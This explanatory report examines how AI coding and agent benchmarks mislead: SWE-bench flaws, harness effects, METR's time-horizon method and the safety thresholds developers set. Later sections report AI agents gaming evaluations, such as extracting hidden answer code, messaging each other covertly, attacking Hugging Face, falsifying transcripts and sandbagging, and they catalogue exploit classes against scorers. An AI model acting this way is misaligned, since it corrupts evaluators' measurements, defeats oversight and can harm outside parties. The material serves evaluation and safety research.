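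The two benchmarks share these faults because their designers built them from ordinary project records. A developer writes tests to check one change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and has no reason to allow for every other correct solution. On Pro, some models also copied solutions from a project's record of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro for this reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

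### Differences between harnesses

A model opens files, runs commands and edits code through other software, called a harness or scaffold, which also supplies its instructions and limits how long it can work. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness shifted scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Brand and Denain give an even larger difference for DeepSeek's R1-0528, which scored 33% with their tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with a different harness. All these differences are larger than the six-point rise in the best score during the six months before OpenAI's audit.

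Other technical choices can also affect scores. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that how the computers running a test were configured could change coding scores by several points, sometimes more than the gap between the top models. Evaluators also leave out tasks that do not run reliably on their systems. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks, and Epoch AI uses 484. These omissions probably make little difference to scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that dropping its 16 tasks would have changed the score of one model, GPT-5 Mini, by 0.1 points.

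The best harness depends on the purpose of the test. To compare models, testers should run them all in the same harness, as the SWE-bench team did in February 2026 when it tested current models itself. Testers who want to know the most a model can do should use the harness its developer built for it, because customers will use that one. If a company runs its own model in a specialised harness and a rival's in a basic one, the difference in scores partly reflects its engineers' work on the harness.

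### Passing tests and mergeable code

Even a correct test, run fairly on a new task, checks only part of what maintainers want. A patch can pass and still violate the project's conventions, lack documentation or break code that no test covers.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. It passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the tests, all lacked adequate new tests, three had inadequate documentation, and one did not do what the issue required. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of these four, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task. The sample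 was very small, and the two projects had unusually high standards.

METR's larger study in 2026 used SWE-bench Verified itself. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to look for wrong tests.

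The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent the reviews were, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score. The models passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so maintainers would have merged their work on about 32%. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

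Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They found that others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem, even though every test had passed.

METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, so the gap may differ for current models. But the results do contradict the common reading that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real issues.

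### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where nobody can observe intelligence or a personality trait directly. SWE-bench Verified was meant to measure the ability to solve real software issues, but its scores also depended on whether a model remembered or guessed unstated requirements and how well engineers had built its harness. The scores also left out much of what makes a patch acceptable. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in ability.

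Many AI benchmarks have weak evidence of validity. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark for language models.

| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
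| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |

More than a fifth of the benchmarks therefore lacked a definition, the first thing that public auditors expect of an indicator. Of those that had one, 47.8% defined a concept that experts dispute, such as "harmlessness". These counts depend partly on the reviewers' judgement, and two people assessing the same paper agreed only moderately well.

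Small differences between models are hard to interpret without statistics. If the 500 tasks were a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a one-point lead over another model could easily be due to chance.

### Testing validity with statistics

Researchers can also test validity by comparing benchmarks with each other. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank models in much the same order, and each should agree less closely with a benchmark that measures something else. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and calculated how closely each pair's rankings agreed.

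Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label. A "reasoning" score and a "knowledge" score may therefore not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks with the same label, however, often agreed only weakly. In some cases, the format of the questions seemed to matter more than their subject.

When researchers scored BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, for accuracy, its ranking of models was closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model. A company could therefore improve its model's reasoning and report the result as progress on bias.

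Two safety benchmarks may disagree because they measure different but legitimate kinds of safety, so low agreement does not prove that either is bad. Benchmarks may also agree simply because larger models do better at almost everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found that earlier statistical methods often produced "abilities" that mostly reflected a model's size. Its own method accounts for size and measurement error separately, and it predicted scores on new benchmarks more accurately than a method that ignored measurement error. Neither study establishes what SWE-bench measures. Desai and colleagues, for example, used only tasks that a model completes in a single reply.

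### What the scores still showed

SWE-bench Verified tracked real progress for a time. In METR's sample of 95 tasks, an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed them on 63. The maintainers also accepted more patches from the newer models. Their acceptance rate seemed to rise more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers the evidence for this weak. Brand and Denain argued in 2025 that a very high score would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves. They did not think this would make engineers unnecessary, since the benchmark left out designing systems and developing most new features.

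Flawed tasks can also leave a ranking intact, but the ranking is reliable only when the flaws affect all the models about equally. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks are impossible, model A solves 70% of the rest, and model B solves 80%. A scores 58.5% and B scores 66.9%, so both scores are too low but B is still ahead. But if A has memorised the answers to 45 of the impossible tasks, it scores 67.5% and overtakes B.

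Models may also rank differently by tests passed than by usefulness. In METR's study, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially lower in quality than the Anthropic models' code.

Press defended the benchmark by pointing out that every benchmark eventually becomes too easy and that models scoring below 93.9% still had room to improve. This reasonably addresses the benchmark's age, but OpenAI's main complaint was that the tests were wrong and the answers had leaked. A model could reach 93.9% partly by remembering solutions.

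### Which coding tests people trust now

No public coding benchmark now has the standing that SWE-bench Verified had in 2025. Epoch AI still publishes scores on it but labels it "Flawed". OpenAI now advises building new benchmarks from scratch, with experienced developers writing the tasks specifically to test models. It has praised GDPval, where professionals write tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the whole result. This method avoids most contamination and does not depend on narrow tests, but it is expensive, and outsiders cannot easily check private tasks.

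The SWE-bench team has moved away from single bug fixes. The team says its CodeClash test, released in November 2025, gives models a goal instead of a specific task, and that ProgramBench, from May 2026, tests whether they can write substantial programs from scratch. LiveCodeBench keeps adding dated problems, so evaluators can use ones that appeared after a model's training. But its problems are short and self-contained, which makes them less realistic than SWE-bench's. These designs address known faults, so there is reason to expect better results from them, but their tests could still be unsound, since SWE-bench Pro also seemed to be an improvement until people examined its tasks.

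A company choosing a coding tool could avoid many of these problems by trying the tool on its own recent issues and having its own developers review the patches. The trial would use the company's real harness and standards, and private code is unlikely to be in the training data. The results might not apply to other companies.

### Audit trails

Ganhotra proposes that every published leaderboard include an "audit trail". It would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated requirements the tests contained, what the designers did to prevent leaks, and how uncertain the scores were. If some tasks were known to be cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would also give a separate score for those. The same rule would cover companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced a score of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its Expert-SWE test without disclosing what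 was in it.

OpenAI came close to this standard in 2024, when it published its reviewers' ratings of all 1,699 tasks. It did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks from either 2026 audit, according to Ganhotra, so other researchers cannot exclude the flawed tasks and recalculate old scores.

Publishing everything would put the list of hidden requirements into training data. Designers could avoid this by showing the details only to independent auditors while a benchmark is in use, and releasing them when they retire it.

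The tasks for a second, cleaner score would also need to be chosen carefully. OpenAI's first audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so removing the 82 flawed ones would correct for tests that were too strict but leave in any that were too lenient, and the new score could be too high. To estimate both kinds of error, auditors would have to review a random sample of all the tasks, including those that every model passes.

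## AI agents that exploit the scoring

The faults in SWE-bench Verified distorted scores even when a model only tried to fix the bug. An AI agent, which is a model that can run commands and edit files by itself, can also raise its score by finding the hidden answers or tampering with the test. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is a form of adversarial Goodhart in which the system being tested games the metric. In June 2026, reward hacking left METR with three estimates of what OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and the highest was about 24 times the lowest.

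### The 50% time horizon

METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times.

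METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β is how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The fit finds the h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most probable, much as Arena fits its ratings.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest.

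### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
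|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under the standard rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If cheating counted as success, the model could complete tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three values robust and regards all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks.

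Counting cheating as failure may underrate a model, because it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The resulting score is still not a guaranteed minimum, because cheating that reviewers miss counts as success. Counting cheating as success treats skill at exploiting the test software as skill at the task.

Discarding the runs makes a model look better if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve, because most of those runs would have failed without the cheating. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, which matter most for locating a strong model's horizon. Other models cheat on long tasks too. A summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) states that at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating.

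### How the rule alone moves the result

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at each of four task lengths.

| Human time | Honest successes | Cheating | Honest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 32 hours | 5 | 8 | 7 |

If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 90%, 75%, 50% and 25% of its attempts, and the fitted horizon is 8 hours. Discarding the 13 cheating runs raises the horizon to about 18 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to about 130 hours, even though the model's behavior is the same in all three cases.

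The longest tasks account for most of the difference. At 32 hours, the success rate is 25%, 42% or 65%, depending on the rule. Under the rule that gives 65%, the success rate stays above 50% at every task length tested, so the horizon comes from extending the curve to tasks four times longer than the longest in the test. A few more cheating runs could change that horizon greatly.

Other choices in METR's method affect the horizon less. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis.

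Equal proportional increases in an AI model's time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI barely rose with task length between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

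METR still had to judge how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, and concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This judgement is reasonable, but OpenAI, which developed the model, supplied the benchmark scores.

### Perfect scores without solving a task

The weaknesses extend beyond METR's tasks. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested eight well-known agent benchmarks with a program that exploited the scoring and solved no tasks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the program scored 100% or almost 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last.

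The team then built a tool, BenchJack, to automate the search for such weaknesses. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied it to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. BenchJack obtained nearly perfect scores on nine and found 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sorted into eight classes.

| Class of weakness | What it means |
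|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share a working environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the solutions |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs material that the agent supplied |
| Manipulable AI judge | Text in an answer can influence the model that grades it |
| Weak text matching | An answer can pass by containing the expected words |
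| Gaps in the scoring logic | Something easier than the task earns full marks |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have altered |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task needs |

Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affected every task mattered far more, because a single flaw could produce a perfect score.

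BenchJack studied each benchmark's code beforehand and had instructions to find exploits, so its results show what was possible, not how other models got their scores. But some models have used such weaknesses without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied the real fixes from the projects' records for roughly a quarter of its correct answers.

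An earlier audit found flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it reviewed, including one that an agent could pass by doing nothing, according to *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents break into software and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

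*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Within hours they worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they had inferred from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would also check how they obtained it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented such a check, so the flags alone would have earned a pass.

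Manheim suggests keeping part of a measure secret. In this case, uncertainty about the scoring deterred the agents from the simplest form of cheating, but it also led them to much more elaborate attempts to discover and defeat the hidden part.

Broken tasks also contributed. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the target in the required way. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), similarly reports that its most striking example of cheating occurred on a task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. A faulty test may therefore encourage cheating as well as lower a score, so evaluators have good reason to confirm that every task has a legitimate solution.

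The agents' communication also undermined the statistics. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that runs are independent, but if one agent finds a cheat and shares it, hundreds of results can change at once. 1,200 runs then contain much less information than 1,200 independent runs would.

### Why unhackable measures are rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) examined mathematically whether a designer can write a scoring rule that no agent could exploit. They call a scoring rule, or proxy, hackable if at least one change in behaviour raises its expected value while lowering the expected value of the true goal, and unhackable if no change does.

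"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that if an agent can choose among all random mixtures of actions, a proxy is unhackable only in trivial cases. Either the proxy or the true goal must be constant, or the two must rank all possible behaviour the same way.

Suppose a coding agent can repair a bug fully, repair it partly, or do nothing. These actions have true values of 10, 6 and 0, but a test awards them 10, 2 and 0 points. The test is hackable even though it ranks the three actions correctly.

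| Behaviour | Expected test score | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair partly | 2 | 6 |
| Repair fully 30% of the time, otherwise do nothing | 3 | 3 |

Switching from the first behaviour to the second raises the score and halves the value. If the agent had to choose one action and repeat it every time, the test would be unhackable, because a higher score would always mean a higher value. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies exist when the choice of behaviour is limited in such ways.

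The theorem does not mean that every benchmark misleads people in practice. In the example, an agent that maximised its score would always repair the bug fully, which is also the best outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposes defining reward hacking by where optimisation ends. The proxy must first correlate with the true goal under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if the behaviour that maximises the proxy is worse, by the true goal, than that ordinary behaviour. By this definition, the coding test would not be hackable.

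### When a model recognises a test

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may look for the scorer, as the ExploitGym agents did, and this can raise its score. It may also do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to, according to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). This finding does not show that models sandbag without a prompt.

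Cheating is also harder to measure when models can tell they are being monitored. NHS hospitals brought in extra staff while officials were measuring their waiting times, and a model might likewise follow the rules more closely when it detects a monitor. METR warns that it could become more worried if future models show much less misconduct, because they may have learned to avoid detection. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety told IT Brew, in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors.

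Mazeika helped create CheatBench, which tests how often agents cheat in ten categories of task. IT Brew reports rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. *CheatBench* (2026) cautions that the wording of the task, the agent's permissions, the grader and the harness all affect its measurements. A low rate may therefore not carry over to a company's own work.

### Reading the transcripts

The main defence is to read the record of what an agent did. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and people to flag suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide how to score them. A full evaluation has about 1,000 runs and typically takes one to two weeks, partly because of these checks.

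AISI used an AI monitor to examine runs from its cybersecurity tests and found that every model had tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its figures as minimums because the monitor can miss cases. It also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them.

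Methods that required fewer resources worked poorly. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often left no written reasoning about the cheating.

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it searched its old transcripts with an AI tool. On the 40 tasks of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and OpenAI's o3 in one. It found no cases for the other models. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss behaviour this rare.

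Transcripts can also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face investigation, agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits, but they still had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. A log that agents cannot alter would prevent the falsification, but investigators would still have just as much to read.

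### Stating the rule in advance

METR already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, so nobody could choose among the three horizons after seeing them. METR also published the other two, so readers could see how much the result depended on the rule. But the rule cannot show how the model would have performed without cheating.

A rule also needs a definition that different reviewers can apply. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands reveal its purpose. The agent need not have stated that purpose, because models differ greatly in how much reasoning they show. Attempts count even if they failed or the agent later reversed them. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked every case that counted. *OWE-Bench* also published 11 borderline cases that it did not count, so others can apply a stricter rule.

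Telling the agent what is forbidden may help too. Mazeika says that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. These instructions also change what the test measures, so evaluators comparing models need to give every model the same ones.

### Isolation and hidden tests

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on isolation, because they tried to repair the benchmarks they had exploited. One round of repairs stopped almost all the original exploits. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks, which already separated the agent from the scorer fairly well. After up to three rounds of repairs, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on two.

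The repairs achieved much less on benchmarks where the agent and the scorer shared an environment, such as SWE-bench Verified. These benchmarks need to be redesigned. Even where BenchJack found no further exploits, a more capable agent might.

Isolation can also make a test less realistic. In one of its cyber evaluations, AISI left internet access on because a human attacker would have it. An evaluator who turns it off prevents the agent from looking up answers, but no longer measures what the agent could do with normal tools.

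Hiding the tests removes the easiest way to game the scoring. Buntz reports that METR found in 2025 that older models had gamed the scoring in every run of certain tasks where they could see how it worked. But GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about a hidden test suite, so hiding tests works only if the agent cannot reach them. An evaluator could keep a second set on another computer and run it after the agent has finished. If the agent did much better on the tests it could reach than on the second set, reviewers could read those transcripts first.

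### Tasks without an automatic scorer

METR has since added tasks that people must judge. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of the designs useful.

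When people judge a task, an agent cannot pass it by tampering with an automatic scorer. But human judgement is slower and more expensive, and reviewers can be inconsistent, as the SWE-bench maintainers were. An agent could also learn what reviewers like and tailor its work to them, as developers could with LMArena's voters.

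## AI developers' safety thresholds and evaluation reports

AI developers also use test results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. The leading companies have written policies that describe dangerous abilities, called capability thresholds, and the safeguards they plan to use once a model has them. They report their findings in system cards, which accompany new models, and in longer risk reports. The developer writes the indicator, measures it and decides what the result means, much as councils certified their own results in the Troubled Families Programme. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving them 1.9 times as fast as before, while Anthropic's threshold for dangerously fast progress is a doubling.

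### Four definitions of danger

The table summarises three thresholds from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, and one from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as given in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's system cards use the labels CB-1 and CB-2 for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons.

| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | What the company plans to do |
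|---|---|---|
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls and protection against theft |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | The model can replace rare experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a novel weapon without recruiting a world-leading specialist | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise governments on detecting the threat |
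| Critical cyber (OpenAI) | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or it can carry out novel attacks on such systems from a general goal | Strengthen safeguards during development and before release |
| Automated AI research (Anthropic) | The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably include automation | Research stronger security, log all critical development work and publish an externally reviewed report |

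At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. A risk report needs approval from both only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI also makes such decisions itself.

The thresholds describe dangers, so it makes sense that none has a date by which a model should or should not reach it, but the reports do have deadlines. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks from automated research or from acting against its developers' aims, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

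The definitions of the weapons thresholds depend heavily on words such as "significantly". In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons development of a moderately resourced state programme. Since May 2026 the test for novel weapons has been whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. A model that halved the time a skilled team needed but could not replace its leading specialist might have crossed the 2025 threshold, but it would not cross the current one. Anthropic says that the new wording follows the actual danger more closely, and it may well do so, since Anthropic considers scarce expertise the main barrier. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

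### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was the first of its models to reach that threshold, and two days later it released the model with restrictions.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models write attacks for known security flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that took control of the computer when someone opened a web file.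 In the operating system, it turned an ordinary user account into one with full control.

A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either condition in the table. OpenAI's summary of its finding matches the first, which requires success against "many" critical systems, but the attacks it described were on only a few. The second sets no number and requires novel attacks on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. A company that wanted to avoid the label could have argued that a few systems were not many, and that tests led by experts did not meet the second condition. OpenAI applied the label anyway, which disrupted its training and release plans. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, and it held back a larger training run until 28 August. At first it offered Astra's advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. Axios'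 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the new safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security.

The standard for releasing a Critical model is much vaguer than the standard for labelling one. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules), Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters behind the model would have stopped some of the remaining 8.5%. But OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release.

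OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when given the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. This is encouraging, although Astra may have recognised that it was being tested.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A threshold such as CB-1 concerns what people can do with a model's help, which tests of the model's own capabilities do not measure directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Participants attempted harmless tasks that together represented a difficult piece of biological work. The main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed the whole workflow.

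In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the task, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Models that did well on written biology tests therefore did not clearly help novices with laboratory work.

The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped novices. Only about nine people completed the workflow, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the result. If AI had doubled the true completion rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about seven times in ten. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although chance could explain those differences too.

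The models dated from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A laboratory trial takes months to plan, run and analyse, which is a serious problem when the product changes several times a year, so Anthropic was sensible to treat newer models as having crossed CB-1 without waiting for a trial to prove it. The trial also has no bearing on CB-2, which concerns well-funded experts.

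### What Claude's share of the code measures

Anthropic publishes many figures on how much Claude contributes to building its successors. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026. The table places this and other figures along the chain from outputs to impact.

| Measure | Result | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% (May 2026) | Share of an output |
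| Code merged per day by each contributor, compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Output |
| Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads" | 26% (August 2026) | Share of an activity |
| Staff's own estimate of their productivity with the best internal model | About 12 times (October 2026) | Opinion about an outcome |
| Growth of benchmark scores, compared with before October 2025 | 1.9 times | Outcome |
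| Share of that acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Impact |

Claude's share of code can rise without any gain in output. If a team used to write 1,000 lines a day by hand and now writes 200 while Claude writes 800, Claude's share is 80% but the team's output is the same. The eightfold rise in merged code is more informative, but code is only a means to research. The extra code may be longer than necessary or belong to projects that nobody would have bothered with before. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

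METR (2026) worked out what eight times as much code might mean for a researcher's total output. One method uses the Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic model in which research output is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β),

where C is code, N is all other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is one half and code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The model allows researchers to substitute code for other work, for example by running more experiments instead of thinking longer about each one.

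Without such substitution, the gain is smaller. If half of every project is coding and AI makes that half eight times as fast, a project that took 16 days takes nine, a gain of about 1.8 times. Amdahl's law describes this limit. Anthropic has run into it in practice, since people now cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. METR still concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output under all the models it used, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before. That is a large assumption, given how many AI patches the SWE-bench maintainers rejected.

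There is evidence of the same gap outside Anthropic. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Releases are a closer measure of what users want than lines of code, and downloads are a closer measure than releases.

Surveys have a similar weakness. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. A researcher who makes ten charts in an hour is working much faster than before, but the extra speed adds little value if only one chart was worth making. METR considered Anthropic's figure of 12 times very weak evidence because staff gave it in informal Slack polls.

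### The automation index

The 26% comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure had been below 1% in February 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, and Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

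Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge work done by AI and the lack of a standard method. If the ratings err in the same way each month, the trend could still be useful. But a newer model may rate the same record differently, so Anthropic would need each new model to rescore some old records.

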